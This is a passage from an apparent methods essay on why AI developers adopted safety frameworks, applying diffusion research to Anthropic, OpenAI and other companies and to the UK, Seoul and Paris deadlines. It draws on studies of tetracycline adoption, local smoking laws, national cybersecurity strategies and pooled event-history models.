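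They then fitted a discrete-time logit, the model described earlier, to 17 months of data on 121 doctors, of whom 105 adopted. The explanatory variables included each doctor's age, position, attitude to science and number of journals, and the share of the colleagues who mattered to him that had already adopted. To measure marketing, they counted the advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines each month. Since doctors remember advertisements for a while, they added each month's pages to what remained of earlier months':

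Mₜ = mₜ + (1 − δ)Mₜ₋₁

Here mₜ is the number of pages in month t, in hundreds, and δ is the share of the accumulated effect that fades each month. A δ of 0.25 fitted best. They calculated the total separately for Lederle and for its competitors.

The table gives the odds ratio for a doctor whose relevant colleagues had all adopted, compared with one with no such colleagues. "Similar position" means that two doctors had ties to the same third parties, so each might have copied the other for fear of losing status.

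| How the model measured exposure | Without marketing | With marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ties, Van den Bulte and Lilien's measure | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Direct ties, Burt's measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Similar position, Van den Bulte and Lilien's measure | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| Similar position, Burt's measure | 2.2 | 1.03 |

In the models that left out marketing, the exposure effect was significant in every row, though only at the 10% level in the top row. When marketing was included, the effect was not significant in any row, and two of the four estimates fell below 1. Lederle's advertising had a significant effect in all four models, but its competitors' advertising did not. In a model with marketing but no exposure variable, the odds of adopting were about 3.5 times as high when Lederle's total advertising was at its peak as when there was no advertising. That model fitted about as well as those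 that also included exposure to colleagues.

The result changed because the share of colleagues who had adopted and Lederle's accumulated advertising both rose month by month, with correlations between the two of 0.68 to 0.80. In a model without marketing, the estimated effect of colleagues therefore included whatever made all doctors more likely to adopt over time. One of the earlier reanalyses used a Cox model, which compares doctors only within the same month, and found no significant effect of colleagues.

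The advertising result has the same weakness. Every doctor has the same advertising figure in any given month, so the evidence for marketing also comes only from comparing 17 months, and anything else that rose in early 1954 would have fitted as well. Van den Bulte and Lilien also chose δ in a model that left out colleagues, which gave advertising the first chance to explain the trend, although the fit changed little for values between 0.15 and 0.30. They acknowledge that their model doesn't separate hearing of a drug from deciding to use it, and so could miss a moderate influence of colleagues on the decision. Doctors' own reports suggest such an influence. Colleagues were the most common final source of information before adoption, at 28% of doctors, compared with 5% for sales representatives. A later analysis, which allowed each city a different level of adoption in each month, again found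 that doctors' networks mattered. Colleagues may therefore have influenced adoption, even though the reversal shows that the original evidence for this was unsound.

*Medical Innovation* could have accounted for advertising. The study began as work for another drug company, Pfizer, which wanted to know whether its advertising worked, and anyone could have counted the ads in old magazines. Before fitting a model, a researcher studying frameworks should list the pressures on companies to publish them.

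By the same check, influence is more plausible for frameworks than it was for tetracycline. A company writing a framework in 2023 had no established product to compare it with, could not test it quickly, and could not easily tell whether it worked, so another company's example would have been useful. But developers were also under outside pressure from an adviser, governments and a public deadline.

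### AI risks in company filings

A much larger record of AI companies' behaviour produced a similar pattern. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that investors would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provide or use AI systems. They used language models to label which of 24 types of AI harm each filing mentioned, and the labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample.

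The question was whether companies had begun to mention a risk because earlier companies had done so. If companies learned from the first to disclose a risk, disclosure should spread gradually after that company's disclosure. If they were responding to a common shock, they should start at about the same time, however long ago the first company had disclosed the risk.

For years, almost no companies followed the early disclosers. Tesla mentioned two types of AI risk in February 2016, and Microsoft mentioned five others in August 2018. At the end of 2022, each of Microsoft's five still appeared in the filings of no more than 5% of companies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, disclosure of many risk types rose together. The share of companies that mentioned any AI harm went from 13% at the end of 2022 to 46% two years later. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of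 risk, 94% were in 2023 or later, and 27% were in the first quarter of 2024.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies began disclosing these risks together after ChatGPT's release, rather than by copying the first disclosers. The long wait after 2016 and 2018 is good evidence that they were not copying the first disclosers, but the evidence that they acted together is less clear. Many companies file their annual reports in the first quarter, so some bunching would occur in any year. The paper calls early 2024 the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT's release, but companies also filed in early 2023, a few months after the release. The peak therefore came more than a year after the release, which left companies time to read one another's filings. ChatGPT could have started the wave and imitation could have enlarged it.

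Allmendinger and colleagues also examined whether AI incidents prompted disclosure. Only 6% of first disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous 12 months, so companies were rarely reacting to their own failures. Incidents of the same type at other companies preceded 98% of first disclosures, but this is weak evidence of learning from others, because such incidents were so frequent that they would precede almost any event. To interpret the 98%, a researcher would need the same figure for companies that did not begin to disclose a risk in a given quarter. If that were also about 98%, the hazard ratio would be close to 1. They therefore say that the incidents can't be used to separate learning from the shock.

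They also could not separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the legal changes that followed it, including a US executive order on AI in October 2023 and the EU AI Act in August 2024. They favour a shared shock over any single rule as the explanation because disclosure rose across risk types at the same time. The study has about ninety times as many adoptions as the framework record. That would solve the problem of low statistical power, but it does not help separate causes that affect every company on the same date.

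### The shared causes of safety frameworks

METR, formerly ARC Evals, is the clearest candidate for a shared adviser, since it was consulting several parties on responsible scaling policies before Anthropic published its own. METR has an interest in claiming credit for the concept, but Anthropic credited METR at the time. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung) also says that METR played a crucial role in popularising the idea.

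If METR consulted OpenAI, OpenAI might have published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 regardless of what Anthropic did. If not, OpenAI may have learned of METR's idea through Anthropic's policy, in which case METR would deserve credit for the idea and Anthropic for spreading it. A list of the participants, with the dates of the meetings and early drafts, would be better evidence of which happened than any model of the publication dates.

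The British government created a second shared cause that autumn, when it asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. Its phrase "responsible capability scaling" is close to ARC Evals' and Anthropic's term, "responsible scaling", so officials probably got the idea from one of them. The government's page of replies, dated 27 October 2023, lists Inflection as well as the six companies counted earlier. Including Inflection would add one adopter to late 2023 under the loose rule.

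The UK government published these replies 38 days after Anthropic's policy and 52 days before OpenAI's framework. The request can therefore explain OpenAI's timing at least as well as Anthropic's example. The White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from several developers that July. If British officials sent their request before 19 September, it might also have led Anthropic to publish sooner.

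Unlike a general change in public opinion, the request went to only some companies. Of the twenty companies that later signed the Seoul commitments, the government had asked six besides Anthropic. Five of those six had published a framework by December 2025, compared with six of the thirteen it had not asked. If the request made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the asked companies would arise about 15% of the time. The comparison is also weak because the government chose the leading developers, which were the most likely to write frameworks anyway.

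At the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, until then a voluntary idea, by the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement, perhaps because it knew the announcement was coming. Over the next eight months at most two signatories published theirs, Magic and possibly Naver, and then seven did so within about two weeks.

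### Testing the February 2025 cluster

Researchers should check how much clustering would happen by chance. Under the null hypothesis that new frameworks appeared at a constant rate after 19 September 2023, each of the eleven followers' dates would be equally likely to fall on any of the 834 days from then to the end of 2025. A given date would have a 14/834 chance, or 1.7%, of falling in the two weeks ending on 11 February 2025, and the expected number of followers in those two weeks would be 0.18.

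Three followers have reasonably firm dates within that window: Meta on 3 February, G42 on about 6 February and Microsoft on 8 February. Amazon, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA published in the same month, but their exact days are uncertain, so the count is between three and seven. Zhu's record of revisions gives a range of 3 to 17 February. If each of those four was equally likely to have published on any day in that range, the best guess is about five.

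The chance of at least *k* followers in the window is the sum of binomial probabilities:

P = sum, from j = k to 11, of C(11, j) × w^j × (1 − w)^(11 − j), where w = 14/834

C(11, j) is the number of ways of choosing j companies from eleven.

This figure is correct only if the researcher chose the window before seeing the dates. A researcher who searched the whole record for its busiest two weeks needs the chance that any two-week window would contain that many adoptions. The chance that *k* particular dates all fall within two weeks of each other, anywhere in the record, is kw^(k−1) − (k − 1)w^k. Multiplying this by the number of possible groups of *k* companies gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one group has dates that close together.

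| Followers in the fortnight | Chance in this fortnight | Upper limit for any fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,400 | 14% |
| 4 | 1 in 42,000 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 5,500 |
| 7 | 1 in 8.6 billion | 1 in 20 million |

With only the three firm dates, the correction matters a great deal, because a cluster of three somewhere in the record would not be very surprising. With four or more, the cluster is hard to explain by chance even after the correction. All seven frameworks also fall within the fifteen days from 3 to 17 February. By the same formula, the chance that some fifteen-day period would contain seven is at most 1 in 13 million, and this calculation doesn't depend on the missing days.

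The full correction is probably too harsh. The Seoul signatories set the Paris summit as their deadline nine months in advance, so a researcher could have predicted beforehand that frameworks would appear just before it. Only the length of the window was chosen afterwards. Trying five lengths and reporting the best would multiply the chance by at most five, which would leave even the three-company figure below 1 in 250.

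The result rules out a constant rate, and with it one simple account of Anthropic's influence. If Anthropic's policy had permanently tripled every company's rate in September 2023, the followers' dates would still have been spread fairly evenly, with more of them early on. Steady imitation would not produce a burst either, because the rate would rise gradually as more companies adopted. Researchers sometimes use the shape of the adoption curve to tell outside pressure from imitation. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* (Rossman and co-authors, 2008) does this for payola, the bribing of radio stations to play particular music. Twelve adoptions are too few to tell similar curves apart, but they are enough to show a burst at a deadline.

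The deadline is therefore the best explanation of why seven companies published that month, but it doesn't explain why they had promised to. If Anthropic's policy or METR's proposal helped persuade governments to ask for frameworks, or made companies more willing to sign, then part of the February cluster is an indirect effect of whichever did so. The drafting history of the Seoul commitments would be much better evidence of this influence than the publication dates, which contain almost none.

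### Remedies and their costs

The standard remedy for a common shock is a period effect, the separate term for each month in the earlier models. It is the safest choice because researchers don't have to list the shocks. But, as described earlier, it also absorbs any influence that reached every company equally.

Period effects also assume that a shock affects every company alike, but the Paris deadline mainly affected companies that had promised to publish by then. A cautious researcher might exclude February 2025. That would leave four adoptions after Anthropic's, and by the formula used earlier, the hazard ratio would have to be about 16 for an 80% chance of detecting it, even with half of the companies exposed.

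The alternative is to measure the shock, as Van den Bulte and Lilien did with advertising pages. For frameworks, a variable could equal 1 in the month the Seoul commitments fell due for each company that had signed them, and 0 otherwise. Unlike a period effect, this variable would leave other variables able to explain a rise in every company's hazard. But each measured shock needs its own variable, eleven adoptions can support only one or two variables, and there are at least three candidate shocks: METR's consultations, the British request and the Paris deadline. The researcher also has to decide how long each shock lasted. Under the 25% monthly decay that fitted the tetracycline data, a shock loses more than half its strength in three months, but nobody knows the rate for a government request.

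Controlling for a shock can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. If Anthropic's policy helped bring about the Seoul promise, a model that holds the promise constant estimates only the influence that did not pass through it. That estimate could be close to zero even if Anthropic had started the whole chain of events. A researcher should therefore report the estimates with and without the Seoul variable and explain what each one measures.

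A more direct check uses a comparison group that the leader could not have influenced. Shalizi and Thomas describe how Elwert and Christakis did this when studying whether a wife's death raises her husband's risk of dying. Husbands and wives resemble each other, so Elwert and Christakis also looked at the deaths of former wives, who resembled the men in the same way but no longer shared their lives. Any apparent effect of a former wife's death reflects this resemblance, and any additional effect of a current wife's death is more likely to be real.

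For frameworks, the equivalent would be a developer that resembles OpenAI but that OpenAI had no reason to watch. If that developer's adoption predicted OpenAI's date as well as Anthropic's adoption did, similarity would explain the prediction. But OpenAI had reason to watch any developer that closely resembled it, so a good comparison company may not exist.

Companies outside the Seoul commitments, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, could serve as a comparison group for the deadline. Seven of the fifteen signatories that still had no framework published one in February 2025. If Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced the same hazard, there would have been a 28% chance that neither published one that month. Two companies are far too few to show that the promise made a difference, and as Chinese companies they differ from most signatories in other ways.

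A placebo outcome is something that the shock should have changed and the leader's move should not, and testing one requires no comparison companies. For example, the British request's nine areas included the labelling of AI-generated content and the reporting of security vulnerabilities, which have little to do with a policy of pausing at dangerous capabilities. If the companies published equally detailed statements on all nine areas that October, the request is a better explanation than Anthropic's policy. If their statements on capability scaling were much fuller than the rest, and fuller than in documents from before September, something besides the request probably influenced them.

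At most 2% of companies mentioned harms to public information, disinformation or concentrations of power in their securities filings, even as mentions of other AI risks spread quickly after 2022. The shock therefore did not simply make companies list every possible AI risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report the risks that could cost them money, which would explain why few mention harms to society at large.

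It is hard to find an outcome that the leader did not affect. If Anthropic's policy made rivals keener to publish about safety in general, their statements on labelling and security would also improve, and the researcher would wrongly attribute that improvement to the government's request. The researcher also has to choose the outcomes before reading the statements, then score them, preferably without knowing which company wrote each one.

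## Telling learning, emulation, competition and coercion apart

Even if a researcher ruled out every shared cause and showed that OpenAI published its framework sooner because Anthropic had published one, the researcher still wouldn't know why OpenAI followed. OpenAI might have concluded from Anthropic's experience that a framework was useful (learning), wanted to look as responsible as Anthropic (emulation), or worried about losing customers and staff to it (competition). Political scientists call such reasons mechanisms of diffusion and usually add coercion, in which a more powerful body makes others adopt a practice.

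The mechanism behind a practice's adoption affects how long the practice is likely to last. Companies that published frameworks because they had evidence that frameworks worked would probably keep them until better evidence came along, while companies that published under government pressure might let theirs lapse once the government lost interest.

### What each mechanism leads us to expect

DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) names three processes that make organisations similar. In the coercive process, an organisation gives in to a body it depends on, such as a government or a large funder. In the mimetic process, an organisation unsure of its goals or methods copies another that seems to be doing well. In the normative process, trained professionals carry the standards of their profession from one employer to the next. Competition is not on the list because DiMaggio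 and Powell thought that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force making organisations alike.

Most researchers now use the four mechanisms in Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006), which opened a symposium on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy. The fourth, emulation, covers most of what DiMaggio and Powell meant by mimetic and normative processes.

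Learning is a change in what decision-makers believe, or in how sure they are, after they see new evidence. Suppose a company thinks frameworks have a 30% chance of being worthwhile, and will publish one if that chance rises above 50%. The leader's framework has an 80% chance of producing a good result in its first year if frameworks are worthwhile, and a 40% chance if they are not. One good result raises the company's belief to 46%, and a second raises it to 63%, so the company publishes after two good results. A bad first result would have lowered its belief to about 13%. A company that learns this way therefore waits for results, and a failure by the leader delays the remaining companies.

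Real decision-makers rarely behave so neatly. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, in the conclusion to a book on the same subject, found strong support for competition and emulation but judged that textbook learning requires too much information and skill in drawing inferences. *Policy Diffusion*, a review of more recent work, adds that politicians interpret other governments' experience according to their own ideology, and care about a policy's political effects as well as its results. Learning can also spread a bad practice across a whole industry if each company assumes that the leader must know something and ignores its own information.

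Emulation is adopting a practice to look like a respected or similar organisation. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish it from learning because learners look at a policy and its effects, while imitators look at who adopted it. Imitators don't need to wait for results, so they can be expected to adopt a policy quickly or not at all. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, note that as a practice gains acceptance, the burden of proof shifts from its supporters to opponents who haven't adopted it.

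Competition means adopting a practice to avoid losing customers, staff or standing to a rival that already has it. Simmons and colleagues assume that the practice affects business within a few years and that each organisation knows who its rivals are. The pressure comes from organisations of similar standing, so a small developer should respond more to other small developers than to Google. Competition can also delay adoption. If a safety framework might force a company to delay a model, rivals without a framework would benefit, so the company may wait to publish its framework until they publish theirs.

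Coercion occurs when a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives. Simmons and colleagues say that to show coercion, a researcher must identify the stronger party, establish that it wanted the practice, and show that the organisations most dependent on it were the ones that adopted the practice. Maggetti and Gilardi don't count coercion as diffusion, because a central body coordinates the spread. This distinction is sensible when assigning credit, because a company that publishes a framework to comply with a law isn't following Anthropic, unless Anthropic's example helped to shape the law.

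| Mechanism | Who follows | How fast | What they copy | If the leader's practice fails or the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Organisations with the same problem and the staff to judge the results | After results appear, with a lasting effect | The parts that worked, adapted to their own needs | Adoption slows, and adopters revise |
| Emulation | Organisations that admire or resemble the leader, or are unsure what to do | Soon after the leader, with a fading effect | The visible form | Little changes unless the leader loses its standing |
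| Competition | Direct rivals | Once the leader starts to gain customers or staff, for as long as it does | Whatever customers and recruits notice | Rivals drop costly parts |
| Coercion | Organisations that depend on the stronger party | Just before a deadline | The required minimum | Adopters cut back or withdraw |

### Smoking laws in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on local laws against smoking. They followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000, and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They then fitted a logit model with a separate term for each year to about 34,000 rows, one for each combination of city, year and type of law.

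The table shows how much each measure changed a city's odds of adopting a law in a given year. The third column comes from models with one mechanism each, and the fourth from a model with all of them. The last column comes from the same joint model, with each measure taken two years earlier.

| Mechanism | Measure | Alone | Jointly | Two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Ten more percentage points of the state's population live under such a local law | +49% | +38% | +28% |
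| Competition | One standard deviation more people in nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own population | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the law | about +200% | +58% | +28% |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | −26% | −29% | −34% |
| Coercion | A state law bars or limits local laws | −94% | −94% | −94% |

Competition slowed the laws down because councils feared that smokers would eat in the next town. The study measures this pressure by relative population. A town scores 5 if its neighbour has no smoking rule and five times as many people, and the neighbour scores 0.2 if the town has no rule either. Coercion also reduced adoption, because a state law gave cities less reason to act or barred them from acting. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a stronger body demands adoption.

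The learning measure records how many people lived under the laws but not whether the laws worked. Shipan and Volden call this the opportunity to learn, and defend the measure by arguing that cities rarely repealed the laws and that health research found them effective. But the measure would also rise if campaigners moved from city to city within a state. Shipan and Volden found that cities were somewhat more likely to act in states with many tobacco lobbyists, and suggest that campaigners who couldn't win in the state capital may have turned to city councils.

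Shipan and Volden expected imitation to fade quickly and the effects of learning and competition to last. With the two-year lag, the imitation coefficient fell by 47%, compared with 23% for learning and 22% for competition. They treat this as support for their prediction and their choice of measures. That support is weaker than it looks because the lagged imitation estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a 10% fall in the odds to an 80% rise, which includes the estimated 58% rise without the lag.

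The strength of some mechanisms depended on city size. When the nearest bigger city had a law, the odds of adopting rose by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and there was no effect at about 1.2 million. Larger cities responded more to the spread of laws across their state, probably because they had more staff to study those laws. If AI developers behave the same way, small ones are more likely to copy than to learn. G42, for instance, wrote its framework with help from SaferAI.

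Learning is easier to identify when researchers can measure success directly. Maggetti and Gilardi describe a 2006 study by Craig Volden, which found that American states were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes that had insured more children while keeping costs low. In 2010 Gilardi found that politicians were, in some circumstances, more likely to copy a policy that had helped those who passed it win re-election. Imitation alone would not explain why the successful versions spread faster. But the two studies measured different kinds of success, and a researcher who looked only at costs and coverage would miss politicians who were learning how to win elections.

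### Allies and cybersecurity strategies

The spread of national cybersecurity strategies is closer to the case of safety frameworks, because a strategy is a public document in which a government sets out how it will handle a new and poorly understood risk. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, collected the date of each country's first strategy between 1999 and 2018. Seventeen countries had one by the end of 2010, and another 80 adopted one over the next eight years. They fitted a Cox model with 94 adoptions, compared with the eleven safety frameworks that followed Anthropic's.

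Their variables were the number of major cyberattacks on a country, its membership of international organisations, and the strategies already adopted by its allies, by countries with the same official language, and by countries with a similar colonial past. In the model with all of these, the hazard ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase was:

| Variable | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
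| Allies' strategies | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.51 |
| Membership of international organisations | 1.24 | 1.02 to 1.50 |
| Major cyberattacks so far | 1.07 | 0.97 to 1.18 |
| Strategies of countries with the same language | 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.11 |
| Strategies of countries with a similar colonial past | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Kostyuk and Sidorova identify alliances as the strongest influence, but their data barely separate the effect of alliances from that of membership in international organisations. Both effects are much smaller than that of Internet use, a control variable with a hazard ratio of 1.95.

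They interpret the result as learning and cooperation, but their examples mostly describe practical help. For instance, the Organization of American States held a two-day event in Jamaica in 2014 to help the government draft its first strategy, and Canada later paid for training across the region. Such help makes adoption easier, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four mechanisms. If the country giving the help also chooses what the strategy should contain, the help comes close to what Simmons and colleagues call soft coercion, in which powerful countries influence others through their control over expertise.

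The model doesn't show that allies coerced one another, because it has no measure of power or dependence. One could test for coercion by checking whether countries that relied on a strong ally for weapons or money adopted sooner than that ally's more independent partners. One clear legal requirement came in 2016, when the European Union ordered its members to adopt national strategies by May 2018. Many already had one, but any member that adopted its first strategy just before the deadline may have been complying with the law.

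The evidence for emulation is also weak. Strategies in countries with the same language or a similar colonial past did not raise the hazard, as they should have if governments copied countries they resembled. Governments may still have copied allies they admired. But allies also tend to share enemies, and the attack variable covers only large, publicly known campaigns, so part of the alliance effect could come from threats the model omits.

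### What randomised information adds

Each of these studies must assume that its controls capture everything that organisations and their neighbours share. An experiment can avoid this assumption by randomly choosing who hears about other adopters. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran one inside a European Central Bank survey of businesses and published it as *Innovation Without Borders?* (2026). According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, the sample had about 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries.

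The researchers asked each firm to estimate what share of similar firms had invested in AI, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Most guessed too low. A randomly chosen half of the firms then saw the true figures, and the other half saw nothing. The informed firms expected to put an average of 10.13% of their investment into AI over the next year, against 8.33% for the others. Both groups had experienced the same product launches, news and regulation, so the difference must be due to either the information or chance.

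The experiment is less informative about the mechanism. The effect was concentrated in firms that had most underestimated adoption in their own country. News about foreign firms made no apparent difference, even where those firms competed for the same customers. This is evidence against simple competition, since a lost customer costs the same whichever country the rival is in. The results fit both learning from firms in similar conditions and a wish to keep up with national peers.

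This part of the result is less secure than the main one. The informed firms saw both figures together, so the researchers had to separate the two effects with a model based on how wrong each firm's guesses had been. They couldn't assign those guesses at random, and firms that badly underestimate their competitors may differ in other ways. The study also measured plans to invest, which are cheaper than investing, and AI tools promise a profit that safety frameworks may not.

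A similar experiment could separate the mechanisms by varying the message. Researchers could tell one group of firms how many of their peers publish AI safety policies, another how well such policies have worked, a third how many customers ask for one, and a fourth what the law will require. There are far too few frontier developers for this experiment, but thousands of firms build products on their models. Detecting a rise in adoption from 10% to 15% with 80% power would take about 680 firms in each group.

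### Safety frameworks against the predictions

The only evidence on frontier developers is the existing record. The table compares a testable prediction from each mechanism with the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Mechanism | Prediction for frameworks | Record | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Companies wait until the first frameworks produce results | All twelve published before Anthropic first activated its policy's stronger protections, in May 2025 | Poor |
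| Emulation | Quick followers, then a fading effect, with the visible parts copied most | Four followers by July 2024, then none for six months; all twelve describe oversight and updates | Fair |
| Competition | The closest rivals follow first, and costly parts spread least | OpenAI and Google DeepMind came first; eight of twelve include conditions for halting development | Fair |
| Coercion | A cluster at a deadline, minimal content, then little more | Seven in the month of the Paris deadline and none in the next ten months, but three of the seven have all nine of METR's elements | Good on timing, poor on content |

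Learning is a poor explanation only if success means preventing harm. When OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, nobody had evidence that a framework had prevented anything. But Maggetti and Gilardi also count ease of implementation and political support as forms of success. OpenAI could have learned within weeks that Anthropic's policy had pleased governments and caused no obvious commercial damage. A company that learned this would have good reason to publish a framework and much less reason to follow it.

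Halting conditions are a demanding part of a safety framework and have spread less than other parts. This pattern fits three mechanisms, so it doesn't show which one was at work. Imitators would copy a framework's structure and leave out the halting conditions. Competitors would avoid promising to stop while their rivals carried on, just as city councils feared losing diners to the next town. Companies under pressure would include only what they had to.

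The content of the late adopters' frameworks is some evidence against pure coercion. If the seven companies had written only enough to meet a deadline, their frameworks should cover less than those of earlier followers. By METR's count, the late adopters' frameworks include an average of 7.1 of the nine elements, compared with 7.5 for the four earlier followers, a negligible difference in groups this small. However, METR scored the versions in force in December 2025, and some companies had revised their frameworks by then.

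The Paris deadline came from a voluntary promise that carried no legal penalty, so it was at most a mild form of coercion. Eight signatories still had not adopted by December 2025. The signatories that met the deadline may have wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of governments and peers, which is closer to emulation.

### Legal duties as coercion

Laws fit the definition of coercion much better. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In the EU, signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers of the most capable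 models whether or not they sign.

All twelve companies had published by February 2025, so none of these measures can have required them to. They could still have published in anticipation of regulation. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and drafts of the Code circulating that winter included a section on safety frameworks. California's legislature had also passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

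Organisations sometimes rush to act before a law takes effect. Shipan and Volden describe how North Carolina barred new local smoking rules but left a three-month window in which councils could still pass them. Councils passed 89 in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before. Those councils were trying to escape the ban, whereas AI developers had no similar reason to publish a framework before a law required one. Companies may have hoped that voluntary frameworks would persuade legislators to ask for less, but publication dates can't show that.

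Since 2025 the laws have probably affected the content of frameworks more than which companies have one. The fuller documents that the Future of Life Institute found all came from companies that already had frameworks. New adopters may be rare, because most of the eight companies without a framework probably fall outside the American laws. IBM and Samsung earn far more than $500 million but have not announced a model large enough for the laws to apply, and most of the start-ups among the others probably earned less than that in 2025. The revenue and model-size thresholds give researchers a comparison that the voluntary period lacked. If coercion is at work, documents should improve at companies above the thresholds and change little at those below.

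A better test will come if the legal pressure ends. Suppose the US Congress overrode the state laws and the EU relaxed its own rules. If OpenAI then withdrew its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for California and the EU, but kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, that would suggest that coercion led to the first and some other motive led to the second. If it kept both unchanged, the law might have started a practice that the company had come to value.

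Most theories of coercion assume that the weaker party would rather resist, but Simmons and colleagues point out that some governments appear to accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want the conditions that come with them. A developer that already has a framework might similarly welcome a law that binds its rivals, because the law would remove the competitive disadvantage of a practice it already preferred.

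### One measure, several mechanisms

The main objection to this whole line of research is that a single measure often fits several mechanisms. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012, which contained 152 attempts to study a mechanism. They counted how often researchers used each kind of measure for each mechanism:

| Measure | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
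|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Geographic closeness | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership of organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Number of earlier adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Success is the only indicator that researchers use mostly for one mechanism. Kostyuk and Sidorova treat joint membership as a sign of learning, but researchers more often use it to measure emulation. Shipan and Volden measure learning by the share of a state's population already under a local law. This is close to a count of earlier adopters, which researchers have also used more often for emulation. A researcher could therefore read the same estimates from either study as evidence of a different mechanism. Maggetti and Gilardi found that the measurement of learning and competition became somewhat more consistent after 2008, but the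 measurement of emulation did not.

Shipan and Volden anticipated the problem and replied that a joint model separates what the measures have in common. A city can also learn from its nearest bigger neighbour, so when they added the learning measure, the imitation coefficient fell by more than half. They treat the remainder as imitation, which is correct only if the learning measure captures all of the learning. If councils learned more from the nearest bigger city than from the rest of the state, some of the remainder is still learning.

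Maggetti and Gilardi recommend designing a study to measure one mechanism well instead of measuring all four badly. Gilardi (2016) again calls for consistent concepts and better measures, now that researchers have established that diffusion happens. Their advice suits the short record of safety frameworks. Coercion is the easiest mechanism to isolate because the laws specify which companies they cover and when they take effect.

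For the voluntary period, documents and interviews are more promising than another model. *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion* (Starke 2013) argues that qualitative methods can identify diffusion and distinguish between its mechanisms, for example by comparing cases. With only eleven followers, a researcher could try to reconstruct every decision. A board paper that reviewed how Anthropic's policy had worked would point to learning, a list of customers asking for a framework to competition, and a lawyer's memo on forthcoming duties to coercion. Emulation is harder to document, since few executives would write that they wanted to look like Anthropic. A draft that compared the company with admired rivals but never discussed results would be a strong hint. Documents from the time are better evidence than later interviews, because almost any company would rather say it had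 learned than admit it had copied a rival or given in to pressure.

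## Pooling practices and inferring who follows whom

Board papers and early drafts would be the best evidence of why one company followed another, but companies rarely release them. A researcher with only public records can still learn more from a small group of organisations by studying many practices at once, so that each company supplies several adoption dates. The researcher can also study pairs of companies and ask which one moved towards the other.

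### Stacking practices in one model

A pooled event history model has a row for each combination of company, month and practice. When a company adopts system cards, its system-card rows end, but its red-team rows continue until it adopts a red-team program. The chance that company *i* adopts practice *k* in month *t*, if it has not done so already, is:

1 / (1 + e^−(κₜ + aₖ + βxᵢₖₜ))

Here κₜ is the monthly term from the earlier models and β is the effect of exposure, which might be the number of close rivals that already have practice *k*. The new term, aₖ, gives each practice its own baseline, because some practices are easier to adopt and more popular than others.

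Without those baselines, the model can detect influence that doesn't exist. Suppose that each year 30% of companies without a popular practice adopt it, compared with 3% for an unpopular one, and that no company influences another. In the second year, a company with one close rival adopts 27% of the practices that its rival adopted in the first year and 12% of those that its rival didn't. The rival's adoptions seem to double the hazard only because both companies are more likely to adopt popular practices.

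Boehmke (2008), in *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Diffusion of Policies with Multiple Components*, found this problem in real laws. He sorted the obesity laws that American states passed between 1998 and 2005 into eleven components, such as school nutrition and physical education. When he stacked the components without separate baselines, adoption by neighbouring states had a positive and highly significant effect. When he added the baselines, the effect shrank and lost significance. Separate models for ten of the components gave no sign of diffusion either, since the only significant neighbour effect was negative.

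The stacked model also assumes that β is the same for every practice. If rivals' example speeds adoption of one practice and slows adoption of another, the pooled estimate may be close to zero. Kreitzer and Boehmke (2016), in *Modeling Heterogeneity in Pooled Event History Analysis*, compared ways of relaxing this assumption on simulated data, then applied them to 29 antiabortion policies. Multilevel models with random coefficients gave the best estimates. These models give each practice its own effect, βₖ = β + uₖ, and estimate how much the uₖ vary around zero. The fewer adoptions a practice has, the more its estimate is pulled toward the average.

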